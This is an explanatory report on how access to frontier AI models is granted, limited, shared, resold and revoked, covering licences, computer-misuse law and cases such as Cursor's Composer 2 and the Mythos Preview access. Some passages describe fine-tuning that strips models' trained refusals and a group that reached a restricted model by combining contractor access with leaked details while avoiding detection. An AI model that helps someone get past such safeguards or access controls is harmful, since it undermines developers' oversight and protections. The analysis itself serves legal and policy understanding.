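# Authorised, Unauthorised and Grey Access to Frontier AI Models: Leaked Weights, Resold Accounts and Partial Permission

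## Weights, API access and the meaning of permission

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the most advanced in existence. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models. Each company decides who may use its models, for what purpose and for how long, but people sometimes get around those decisions. In 2026, people without Anthropic's approval gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted to selected organisations. Resellers also pool paid accounts and sell strangers access to them through servers known as relays. Whether such a user counts as authorised depends on what the user has obtained and who gave permission to whom.

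### The file and the service

The output a model produces from an input, such as a question, depends on its weights, which are numbers that the developer's computers adjusted during training. A large model has billions of them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes weights as the numerical values a model has learned in order to meet its developer's objective. For practical purposes, the weights are a file, and anyone with that file and powerful enough computers can run the model without asking the developer.

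Most users never handle that file. They use a website or an API (application programming interface) to send requests over the internet to the provider's computers, which run the model and return only the output. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. Some companies control a customer's dealings with the helper, while others let the customer take it home.

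According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a provider that runs the model itself can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot odd activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a user and retire the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all these controls over that copy. Deleting the original upload does little to help because, as NTIA points out, people who already have the file can share it by other routes.

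Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can remove the refusals that the developer trained into a model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, though that model is old, so the price is a poor guide to what a current one would cost. Removing refusals is common. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", meaning that someone has edited out their refusals.

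An API does not give the provider complete control over how a model is used. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and researchers have used this to strip protections from GPT-4. The provider can see this fine-tuning happen, though, which it cannot do with a downloaded copy. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that a provider can filter the training data a customer submits through an API, whereas nobody can do this for a customer who has downloaded the model. Customers can also save a model's outputs and train a second model on them, which is called distillation, and they keep those outputs even if the provider later closes their account.

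A provider's power to revoke access also does little until the provider uses it. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left an API key, the password-like string that identifies an account, in public code. The security company GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. It warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. Anyone who found the key in those two months could have queried unreleased models until xAI revoked it, but could not have obtained the model files.

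A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, but may be able to limit its use. A very large model will not run on a home computer, so whoever holds the copy may have to rent machines from a cloud company, which the developer or a court can contact. NTIA makes this point about takedown requests, saying they are more likely to work on large, heavily used models than on small ones.

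### Forms of deployment between the two

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a range of release options between keeping a model's weights private and publishing them. The forms that matter for permission differ mainly in who holds the weights.

| Form | Who holds the file | Who can watch its use | How access ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer | The developer disables the account |
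| Cloud company's API | The cloud company, by agreement with the developer | Mainly the cloud company | The cloud company suspends the customer |
| Customer's own machines | The customer | The customer | The customer deletes the copy |
| Phone or other device | Every buyer, perhaps in encrypted form | Nobody, unless the device reports back | An update removes the file, if the device installs it |
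| Named researchers | Each researcher | Each researcher | Each researcher deletes the copy |
| Published under a licence | Anyone who downloads it | Only the person running it | The developer has no practical means |

Cloud hosting looks to the customer exactly like a developer's API, but another company runs the model. It is common even for closed models. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists both GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as available through third parties as well as from their developers. Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs models from several developers. According to AWS's *data protection* page, it keeps them in accounts that Amazon's staff operate and the developers cannot enter. Some developers require Amazon to have people review customers' use, but AWS's *Data retention* page says the developer takes no part in that review and does not receive the content. The developer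 therefore permits Amazon to host the model, Amazon permits the customer to use it, and the developer relies on Amazon to notice when something goes wrong.

Each company in such an arrangement is another place from which a file can leak. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the company first found no sign that anyone had reached its customers' models, but in November confirmed unauthorised access to incomplete model weights. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the attackers in the second intrusion broke into the cloud provider that houses Fireworks AI's servers. Even a careful customer of Fireworks AI may never have heard of that provider.

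When a copy of the weights is on the customer's own machines or on a phone, the developer can control its use only through the contract and whatever technical restrictions it built into the software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for hardware that would physically guard weights, partly because a thief could otherwise strip the safeguards and spread an unrestricted version. With such hardware, someone could have the machine but be unable to extract a usable copy of the weights. This is a research agenda, though, and a developer shipping weights today cannot rely on it.

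Giving access to named researchers extends the same trust to many more people. Meta released LLaMA this way in 2023, and its weights soon leaked online. A developer that publishes its weights no longer chooses who receives them, but it can still limit what it permits. Some licences forbid certain uses or restrict redistribution, though NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce. A person can therefore obtain an "open" model lawfully and then use it in a way its licence forbids.

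### Authorised, unauthorised and grey

Access is authorised when the developer, or someone the developer empowered to decide, has permitted this person to use the model in this way, and the permission is still in force. The scope of a permission is the set of limits on who may use the model, where, for what purpose, with what software and until when. Permission often passes through several companies before it reaches a user, as with Bedrock, and that sequence is called the permission chain.

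Access is unauthorised when the user has received no valid permission at all, as when a burglar copies weights off a server. A stranger who had found and used the xAI key would also have been unauthorised, because the employee had permission but never offered it to anyone. The fact that a server accepts a key does not show that the person using it has permission.

Grey access lies between these. Someone has granted permission, but it does not cover the recipient, the use or the transfer in question. People often call such access "partly authorised", a phrase that can describe quite different facts.

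In an invented example, a developer called Brightwell sells Castle Freight, a haulage company, an API account for its largest model and the weights of a smaller model to run on Castle's own servers. The contract lets Castle's employees use both models to plan deliveries, forbids Castle from giving anyone else access, and ends on 30 June.

In March an analyst employed by Castle uses the API account to write training data for a chatbot that Castle hopes to sell. The account is hers, and the contract has months to run. Castle's permission is real, but it covers planning deliveries, and building a chatbot exceeds it.

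In April, Castle's IT manager copies the smaller model onto a drive for an outside software firm that is repairing the delivery system. He tells the firm that everything is cleared. Castle is entitled to use the weights but not to license them to anyone, so it cannot give the firm valid permission, though the firm may honestly believe that it has. If the contract had allowed contractors, the same handover would have been authorised.

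On 1 July the contract is over, and Castle's permission has lapsed with it. Nobody at Brightwell disables the key, nobody at Castle deletes the file, and the planners go on planning deliveries as they did in June. Brightwell can end the API access in a minute by disabling the key. But to end the use of the weights, it needs Castle to delete its copy, and it has to trust Castle to say truthfully whether it has.

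The first case depends on the permitted uses, the second on Castle's power to sublicense, and the third on the date. The same case can also involve more than one fault. If the software firm is still running the model in August, it holds a copy from a company that could not license it, under a contract that has since expired.

All three of Castle's lapses are grey, but none is legally difficult under the contract, because a court would have little trouble finding that Castle broke its terms. A case is "unsettled" when everyone agrees on the facts but the law has no agreed answer. Suppose the software firm's copy ends up on a public website and a student downloads it. The student would accept that Brightwell never permitted this. But whether copyright protects a file of numbers that a training process computed and no person wrote is an open question that Brightwell's contract does not resolve.

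### Four kinds of rule

A developer's terms of service are a contract, and a customer who breaks them can lose the account and may owe damages. Someone who never agreed to the terms is generally not bound by them.

The main computer access laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain, make it an offence to get into a computer system without permission. Because these laws protect machines, they apply much more naturally to a break-in or a stolen API key than to a person running leaked weights on their own computer.

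Trade secret law prohibits people from improperly obtaining, using or disclosing valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The glossary to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines copyright roughly as the exclusive rights of an original work's creator to use, copy and distribute it.

Under export controls, a government can require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, or to certain recipients. The owner's consent does not replace that licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export control system that matters most for AI.

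Each of these has its own test, so a transfer can pass one and fail another. Castle's April handover broke the contract. It probably gave no grounds for a claim under computer access law, since the software firm never entered a Brightwell machine, and the firm's liability under trade secret law would depend on what it knew or should have known. If Brightwell had instead agreed in writing to let Castle send the smaller model to a partner in a country under US embargo, the transfer would have complied with the contract, but the government could still have forbidden it.

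The form of access can also affect how export rules apply. BIS had long advised that supplying computing capacity is a service outside its rules, because the supplier sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice, which concerned rented computing power, not model APIs. By the same reasoning, though, export rules might treat sending weights abroad differently from answering a foreign customer's requests.

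In November 2026 the bureau partly reversed itself. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirm that the rule also removed the export classification for AI model weights, which the bureau had created in January 2025 and never enforced. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for all of the new rule, because the bureau had earlier backed a bill to extend its powers over remote access that Congress has not passed. A data centre may therefore be unsure whether the licence requirement would survive a challenge, even if it knows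 exactly who its customers are and how many chips they use.

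## How developers grant, limit and withdraw access

Nearly everyone who uses a frontier model does so under a standard contract, which they accept when they open an account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish separate terms for consumers and for businesses that use their APIs. The contract also affects people who never accepted it, because a company that resells a model or builds an app on it can give its customers only the permission it has.

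### What the standard terms permit

The developers revise their terms often, and the version in force on the day of use applies. In 2025 and early 2026, the three companies' terms differed more in wording than in substance.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted resale. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from reselling its services without its express approval, and OpenAI's barred them from buying, selling or transferring API keys. Google's API terms barred customers from sublicensing an API or offering other people a product that does much the same thing.

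These clauses still allow ordinary apps. Anthropic's commercial terms let a customer use Claude, its family of models, to power products for the customer's own users. Someone who pastes a lease into a contract-checking tool built on Claude therefore has permission, even if she has never heard of Anthropic. A relay that forwards strangers' requests unchanged does not give those strangers permission.

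Some products are harder to classify. A coding assistant sends the model almost anything its user types, but adds the ability to search and edit the user's files. Whether that makes it a new product or just a better interface to the API is a matter of degree. Large companies can avoid the question by negotiating. OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners.

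Google's API terms require developers to keep their credentials confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic tell individual subscribers not to share their login details or let anyone else use their account. Two flatmates who split one subscription break this rule, even though either could easily have opened an account, and the one who did not sign up has grey access.

Each developer also publishes a list of the countries where people may use its models. None of the three lists includes mainland China, and Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) links ChatGPT's absence there to the growth of Chinese models such as Alibaba's and Baidu's. A subscriber from Berlin who travels to Beijing still has a valid account, but using it there is out of scope.

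Permission can depend on the software that sends the request. API customers pay for each request according to its length, while subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, which can be much cheaper for heavy use. Some programmers connected other companies' coding tools to their Claude subscriptions to get the lower price. In early 2026 Anthropic stated that subscription logins were for its own apps and that other tools should use API keys. A programmer who ignored this exceeded her permission, even though she was using her own account and a model she was allowed to use.

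The clause with the widest commercial reach concerns competing models. OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs to develop models that compete with its own, Google forbids using its services for that purpose, and Anthropic forbids both building competing products and training competing models. Distillation is the obvious target, but "compete" is vague. A bank that trains a small model on Claude's outputs to sort its own email hardly competes with Anthropic, but a start-up that sells the same model to other banks might.

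Rivals have broken these clauses or been accused of doing so. OpenAI says Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, which resemble xAI's own. According to *Cursor выпустил модель Composer 2*, a Russian news report on vc.ru, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in February 2026 of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts.

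### Limits based on who owns the customer

A list of supported countries does little to stop a company that can set up a subsidiary in one of them. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that firms from restricted regions were using Anthropic's services through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. It argues that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate, and that the firms could use distillation to advance their own models.

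Anthropic therefore extended its ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not permit its products, wherever the organisation is based. This includes any entity in which companies headquartered in such jurisdictions own more than 50%, directly or indirectly. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups the ban could affect.

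Direct ownership is easy to check, but indirect ownership takes some arithmetic. Suppose Lanhai, an invented company headquartered in Shenzhen, owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 70% of a software firm in Dublin. The Dublin firm wants a Claude account. Singapore and Ireland are both supported countries.

The holding company is excluded because Lanhai owns 60% of it. Whether the Dublin firm is excluded too depends on how Lanhai's indirect stake is calculated. Multiplying Lanhai's 60% by the holding company's 70% stake in the firm gives 42%, which is below the 50% threshold. The US Treasury, when it applies its own 50% rule for sanctions, instead looks at each link in the ownership chain separately. Under that method, the holding company's entire 70% stake counts as Lanhai's because Lanhai owns most of the holding company, so the Dublin firm is excluded.

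Anthropic's announcement does not specify how to calculate indirect ownership. The method probably makes no difference for this firm, because the 50% figure is only one way to meet the broader test of control. Lanhai can choose the holding company's board, which can choose the Dublin firm's board, so it controls the Dublin firm by any ordinary meaning of the word, whatever percentage comes from multiplying the ownership stakes.

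Suppose Lanhai sells shares until it owns 45% of the holding company, and the holding company buys the whole of the Dublin firm. Both methods then put Lanhai's stake in the firm below half. If a single Singaporean investor holds the other 55% of the holding company, the Dublin firm looks eligible. If thousands of small shareholders hold that 55%, Lanhai may still win every vote, and Anthropic could exclude the firm under the control test. If a company in Beijing owns 10% of the holding company, the two Chinese stakes come to 55%. Anthropic used the plural "companies" when it wrote about ownership, which suggests that it adds such stakes together, though it did not say so explicitly.

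The 50% threshold counts only ownership by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. If a Chinese citizen living in Singapore personally owns a start-up there, the ban would not cover it unless Anthropic found that it was controlled from China in some other way. The nationality of the customer's staff does not affect the threshold either.

A rule based on ownership is hard to enforce. Anthropic can see where a request comes from, but it has to learn who owns a customer from company registers or from the customer itself, and a customer can hide its owner behind a shell company. An honest customer can also lose its permission if its parent company sells it to a buyer in an unsupported region, even if its use of Claude doesn't change.

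### Permission that passes through other organisations

The table sets out what usually happens on each route by which permission leaves a developer. An individual contract can always provide otherwise.

| Route | Who admits the user | Whom the user may admit in turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's consumer terms | The developer | Nobody |
| Developer's business terms | The developer | Its own staff and the users of its products |
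| Cloud host | The cloud company, within limits the developer sets | The same people as under the business terms |
| Approved reseller | The reseller, within its approval | Its own staff, but not further buyers |
| Restricted preview | The developer, by name | Only people the developer has agreed to |
| Work as a contractor | The company that hired the contractor | Nobody |
| Research licence | The developer, on application | Nobody, or named colleagues |
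| Open-weight licence | The developer, by publishing | Anyone, on the licence's conditions |

A cloud company can admit a customer without asking the developer, but it cannot waive the developer's conditions. Amazon, for instance, requires Bedrock customers to accept the licence terms of the model's developer. A customer with an AWS account in good standing can therefore still lack Anthropic's permission. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's ownership ban covers more than its direct customers.

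A buyer who goes through a reseller has permission only if Anthropic has approved the reseller, and only within the limits of that approval. The buyer may never see the document that grants it. An unapproved reseller may still be a paying customer with a genuine account, and its service will look the same to the buyer. It is safer to ask Anthropic than the reseller, because an unapproved reseller has an incentive to claim approval.

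In a restricted preview, the developer chooses organisations one at a time, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. A developer can also offer one model under two sets of permissions. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic described the two as the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. A Fable 5 customer who found a way to query Mythos 5 would be using the same underlying model without permission. A US government directive later led Anthropic to suspend both for a time.

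Contractors get their access from the company they work for. A security consultant hired to test a bank's systems may use the bank's account for that job if the bank's contract with the developer covers contractors. She may not use it for her next client, and she cannot authorise a friend to use it. The same limits apply to people who work for the developer itself, such as outside testers of an unreleased model. Their accounts often let them do more than they have permission to do, because it is easier to give someone an account than to restrict it to one task.

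Meta licensed LLaMA to researchers for non-commercial work only and considered their applications case by case. An approved researcher could study the model but could not approve anyone else.

### Open-weight licences and the Kimi K2.5 dispute

A developer that publishes weights lets anyone pass them on, but usually attaches conditions. The least restrictive licences come from ordinary software. The MIT licence, for example, allows people to use, change, sell and redistribute a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Some developers write their own, stricter terms. Meta required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence to its Llama models. For Llama 4, it also withheld permission from companies based in the European Union, although Europeans could use products that other companies had built on the model.

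Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 under the MIT licence with one change. According to *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in its interface. vc.ru describes the same clause as a ban on use by products that large, which would be a much stricter limit.

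In March 2026 Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. The company said it had continued training a base model but did not say whose. A developer who goes by Fynn set up a server to record the requests Cursor sent and found an internal model name that began with "kimi-k2p5".

Sing Tao Headline's *美企编程工具Cursor被揭用中国AI模型训练 Kimi：骄傲成为其基础模型* (2026) reports that Du Yulun, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then posted that his team had tested Composer 2's tokeniser, the component that splits text into pieces for the model to process, and found that it matched Kimi's exactly. Du publicly questioned Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor. vc.ru quotes the post as saying that Du was almost certain this was Moonshot's model with extra training, and was shocked that Cursor had neither respected the licence nor paid. He later deleted the post, and only copies made by others remain.

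Moonshot's official account took the opposite position on 20 March. It congratulated Cursor and said that the company used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which hosted both the training and the running of the model, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the post on his blog (Willison, 2026).

Cursor never denied the technical finding. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* quotes Aman Sanger, another co-founder, calling it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own coding benchmark, against 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about three quarters of the total computing had gone into Cursor's own training. That is a fair reply to the charge that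 Composer 2 was merely Kimi under another name, but Cursor still needed Moonshot's consent to start from Kimi, however much training it added later.

The public licence alone supports half of Du's complaint. Cursor's reported revenue of more than $2 billion a year comes to about $167 million a month, over eight times the threshold, so it would have had to display the name. But if *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* reports the clause accurately, Cursor would not have owed Moonshot any money under it.

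The partnership matters because a company can negotiate its own terms for Kimi K2.5 instead of using the public licence, which is open to anyone. If Moonshot agreed different terms with Fireworks AI that also covered Fireworks AI's customers, then Cursor's permission came through Fireworks AI and the display clause may never have applied.

The timing of the deal is uncertain. VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* suggests that Moonshot's researchers may not have known about it, or that the companies may have made it after the row began. It also attributes to Moonshot a statement that Fireworks AI's agreements ensured compliance with the licence, but those words are not in the post that Willison preserved. Moonshot confirmed that it had authorised the access, but did not say when it had done so or whether the agreement removed the duty to display the name.

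Composer 2 is best classified as authorised. Moonshot is the party that could have complained, but it publicly confirmed permission, which would make it hard to sue over the same use later, even if the paperwork was late. Du's tokeniser test was good evidence of where the model came from, but no test of a model can show whether two companies had a contract.

### Cutting off a service

Five months later Cursor was in another dispute about permission, this time over its access to OpenAI's models. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

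OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, citing xAI's violations and an earlier breach by Twitter, which Musk also owns. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking its contract. This is OpenAI's account, and the company had spent the year fighting Musk in court. But OpenAI did not need to prove a breach, because its contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, even if Cursor's staff, software and use of the models stayed the same.

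OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it described as the maximum under the contract. Existing models stayed available during that time, but OpenAI withheld future ones. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after the shutoff by entering their own API keys (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI would then have dealt with each programmer directly, with Cursor only carrying the requests.

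OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access and, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, set no new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had named in August as a reason for caution.

OpenAI said that the agreement contains stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs. Neither company has published those protections, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that they did not disclose the financial terms either. Cursor had permission throughout, but without these details outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI obtained real safeguards against distillation or decided that it wanted the customer.

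Anthropic moved faster against Windsurf, another coding tool. In June 2025, amid press reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice before cutting off nearly all the Claude capacity that Windsurf bought directly. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, and it let users bring their own API keys. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Claude returned to the product.

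The Windsurf case shows that revocation has limits even when a model is offered as a service. Anthropic closed one permission chain, but Windsurf could still reach the same model through cloud hosts and its users' individual accounts. To exclude a company completely, a developer would also have to get its cloud hosts to refuse that company and stop the company's users from connecting their own accounts.

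Disabling a key cuts off access immediately and without the customer's help, but it does not affect outputs the customer has already saved. Only a contract or a court can limit what the customer does with those, which may be why OpenAI included outputs in its new agreement with SpaceX.

### Recalling a published file

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a set of language models, and put the weights of two of them online under the Apache 2.0 licence. The team took them down within about a day and explained that it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a check for abusive or hateful output that Microsoft required before release. By then other people had downloaded the weights, and they uploaded copies to Hugging Face. Hosting companies went on to sell access to the largest model.

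Microsoft had no practical way to reach those copies, and the licence gave it little legal help. Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to anyone who keeps to its conditions. Each recipient receives this licence from the original licensor and may redistribute the work. Someone who downloaded a copy from a stranger's page a month after the takedown therefore had much the same permission as someone who got it from Microsoft on the first day.

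Microsoft's team missed a required step, but that is a weak reason to say Microsoft never properly approved the release. The team published the weights openly as Microsoft's work, and outsiders could not have known which internal tests it had run. It would be different if an employee had secretly uploaded a model with a false licence, because a licence is invalid if the person who grants it has no right to do so.

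Meta's Llama licences give the developer more power than Apache 2.0 does. Meta can terminate the agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model. Meta has a claim against a company it can identify, and a large company with lawyers and a reputation would probably comply. The clause has no effect on an anonymous user with a copy on a home computer unless that user chooses to obey it.

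## Shared, stolen and mistakenly opened access

Anyone who sends a request to a model through an API is using someone else's computer. Doing that without permission can be a crime as well as a breach of contract. But the criminal law is narrower than most developers' terms, so a customer can seriously breach those terms without committing an offence.

### The American statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The Act covers practically every computer connected to the internet. A victim can also sue, usually after losing at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion. A model's reply is information from the provider's computer, so sending a prompt and reading the answer probably counts as obtaining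 information.

Congress did not define "without authorization", and courts give the words their ordinary meaning of no permission to use the computer. The Act defines "exceeds authorized access" as entering a computer with permission and then obtaining or altering information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

Courts disagreed for years about whether employees violated the CFAA by using a permitted login for a forbidden purpose, until the Supreme Court settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000 from a man who was working with the FBI. His job entitled him to search the database, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA.

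The Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. She compared this to a gate that is either up or down. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, so his corrupt motive made no difference under this Act. Barrett also worried that the government's reading would criminalize employees for sending personal emails from a work computer. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought that in ordinary life permission depends on purpose. For example, a valet may take a car to park it, but not for a joyride.

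Castle Freight's analyst used her employer's account in March to write training data for a chatbot. Her position is much like Van Buren's, in that her purpose alone does not make her access a crime.

A password clearly counts as a gate. In a footnote, *Van Buren* left open whether only technical barriers count, or whether limits in contracts and policies count too. The law is therefore unsettled when a customer's key works for two models, the contract allows only one of them, and the customer queries the other.

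Federal prosecutors are unlikely to bring that case. In 2022 the Justice Department told them not to charge anyone with exceeding authorized access if only a contract, terms of service or an employer's policy put the information off limits. But this policy does not stop a developer from suing, and the Department can change it.

### Borrowed passwords and revoked permission

David Nosal left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, to set up a rival business, and two colleagues left to work with him. After Korn/Ferry cancelled their logins, the two colleagues kept searching its candidate database with the password of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there and let them use it.

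The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled on the case in *United States v. Nosal* (2016), known as *Nosal II*. It held that the two had acted without authorization because only Korn/Ferry could decide who used its computers, even though the assistant had a valid password and agreed to share it. The court also upheld Nosal's conviction as an accomplice, although he had not run the searches himself.

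Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented because he thought the ruling could make ordinary password sharing a federal crime. The majority answered that the case concerned former employees whose access the employer had expressly revoked. That leaves some doubt about a person who borrows a login but never had their own. But the majority's main reason, that an employee cannot give away her employer's permission, applies equally to that person.

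The same court decided *Facebook v. Power Ventures* a week later. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place. In December 2008, with its users' consent, it began sending promotional messages through their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures switched addresses and carried on.

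The court held that Power Ventures could reasonably have relied on its users' consent until Facebook's letter arrived. After that, it needed Facebook's permission as well. The judges compared this to a man who has borrowed a friend's key to a safe deposit box but is banned from the bank. He needs permission from both the friend and the bank to reach the box. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA.

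A clear written notice can therefore turn a contract dispute into a possible CFAA case. Castle's contract ended on 30 June, but its key still worked in July and nobody told the planners to stop. A court could reasonably hesitate to call that a computer crime. If Brightwell withdraws its permission in writing and the planners carry on, Castle's position will closely resemble that of Power Ventures. The ruling would also create legal risk for the maker of a coding tool if an AI developer had told it to stay off the developer's servers altogether, even if the tool's users supplied their own API keys. Anthropic did not impose a complete ban of this kind on Windsurf.

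Sharing can also be much more open than in *Nosal II*. In November 2024, artists whom OpenAI had invited to test Sora, its video generator, put up a public page that let anyone use it. They were protesting against what they called unpaid testing and publicity work. OpenAI suspended the testing programme within hours. The artists had permission to use Sora but not to extend that permission to the public, so visitors to the page had grey access. Many visitors probably didn't know the artists lacked this power, and a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that they intended to use the model without authorization.

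### Consent under British law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and has no consent from anyone who is. Running a program counts as access to it, so the Act can apply to someone who sends prompts to a model without copying its weights.

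Because the test is consent, the person in charge can limit access with an instruction as well as a password. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered such a limit in a 1999 case about whether to extradite a man named Allison to the United States. His alleged accomplice worked for American Express in Florida, where she was allowed to look at the customer accounts assigned to her. She looked at others and passed on details that fraudsters used to withdraw money from cash machines. The Lords held that permission to see some accounts did not extend to others of the same kind, even though her login could open them.

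It is harder to decide whether an improper purpose makes access unauthorised. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), two police officers had obtained car records from the police computer for private reasons, and the court held that they had not committed this offence. The House of Lords later rejected some of that court's reasoning but thought the result was probably right, because the officers had asked an operator whose job was to run such searches. *Bignell* resembles *Van Buren* but is a weaker precedent.

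British law offers less protection to people who say that a website was technically open. In 2005 a London magistrates' court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, and fined him £400. He had donated to a tsunami appeal, worried that the site was fraudulent, and altered the web address to test it. Other courts don't have to follow a magistrates' decision, but the case shows that a person can break the Computer Misuse Act without stealing a password or doing any damage.

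### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the model found thousands of unknown security flaws in testing and wrote working attacks that used them. Anthropic offered it for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. It named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave about 40 more organisations access. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* puts the later total at about 200 organisations.

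Two weeks after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. They belonged to a channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased models.

One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company, which Bloomberg did not name, and had permission to use Anthropic models and software for that work. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group combined the contractor's access with leaked information and an educated guess about where Anthropic had put the new model. No one has reported that the group obtained the model's weights, although some headlines called the incident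 a leak.

Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause harm. The group asked Mythos to build simple websites and avoided cybersecurity tasks, partly so that Anthropic would not notice them. The source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

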